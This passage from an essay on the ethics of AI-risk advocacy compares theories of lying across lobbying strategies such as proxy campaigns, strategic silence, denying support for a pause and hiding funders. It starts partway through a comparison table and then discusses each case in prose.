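| Asks for less and says so | No | No | Yes |
| Says nothing about extinction unless asked | No | Only if it means to mislead, or the listener is entitled to be told | Often |
| Denies that it wants a pause | Yes | Yes, if people believe it | Almost never |
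| Campaigns on a proxy issue | Not if its statements are true | Yes, if it implies that this is its main concern | Only if the issue justifies the policy |
| Hides a funder | Only if it makes a false statement about its funding | Usually | Only if openness would endanger the funder |

None of the theories condemns a group for asking for less than it wants if it says so, even if it argues hard for the smaller measure. Nearly all of them condemn a group for denying that it wants a pause when it does. Only someone who judges acts purely by their consequences could approve of the denial, and even Sidgwick would want to be nearly certain that it would stay secret and that few others would do the same. A group that is asked about a pause and talks about audits instead, as Bronston might have, isn't lying on the traditional definition. Saul would think the answer as bad as a lie, and Barber would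 call it dishonest if the speaker meant the senator to take it as a no.

The theories disagree more about silence. A group that meets a senator to discuss one clause of a bill doesn't have to list everything it fears. But if the senator asks what worries it most about AI and it names bioweapons when the true answer is extinction, it has lied. The case is harder if the senator never asks but plainly assumes that the group has no larger worry. On the traditional definition, the group isn't lying by staying silent, and some philosophers would say that it isn't deceiving the senator either. Alfour would call the silence a lie, and Carson would ask whether the senator had good reason to expect the group to speak up. Someone invited as an expert on AI risk should correct the senator, because the senator invited them to explain those risks.

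A proxy campaign is easiest to defend when the group would support the measure even if its larger fear proved baseless. A group that fears extinction can honestly campaign for child safety rules if it thinks children need them. The campaign becomes misleading when the group tells parents that protecting children is its purpose, or quietly adds provisions that do nothing for children. A sentence on the group's website about its larger concern would remove much of the deception, though parents who never visit the site could still be misled.

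Donors sometimes have good reasons to stay anonymous. In 1958 the US Supreme Court ruled that Alabama could not force the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People to hand over its membership lists, because members whose names had become public had faced threats and lost their jobs. A group can openly defend that kind of privacy by explaining why its supporters need protection. A company that pays for a children's safety coalition and leaves its name off the website cannot point to a comparable danger.
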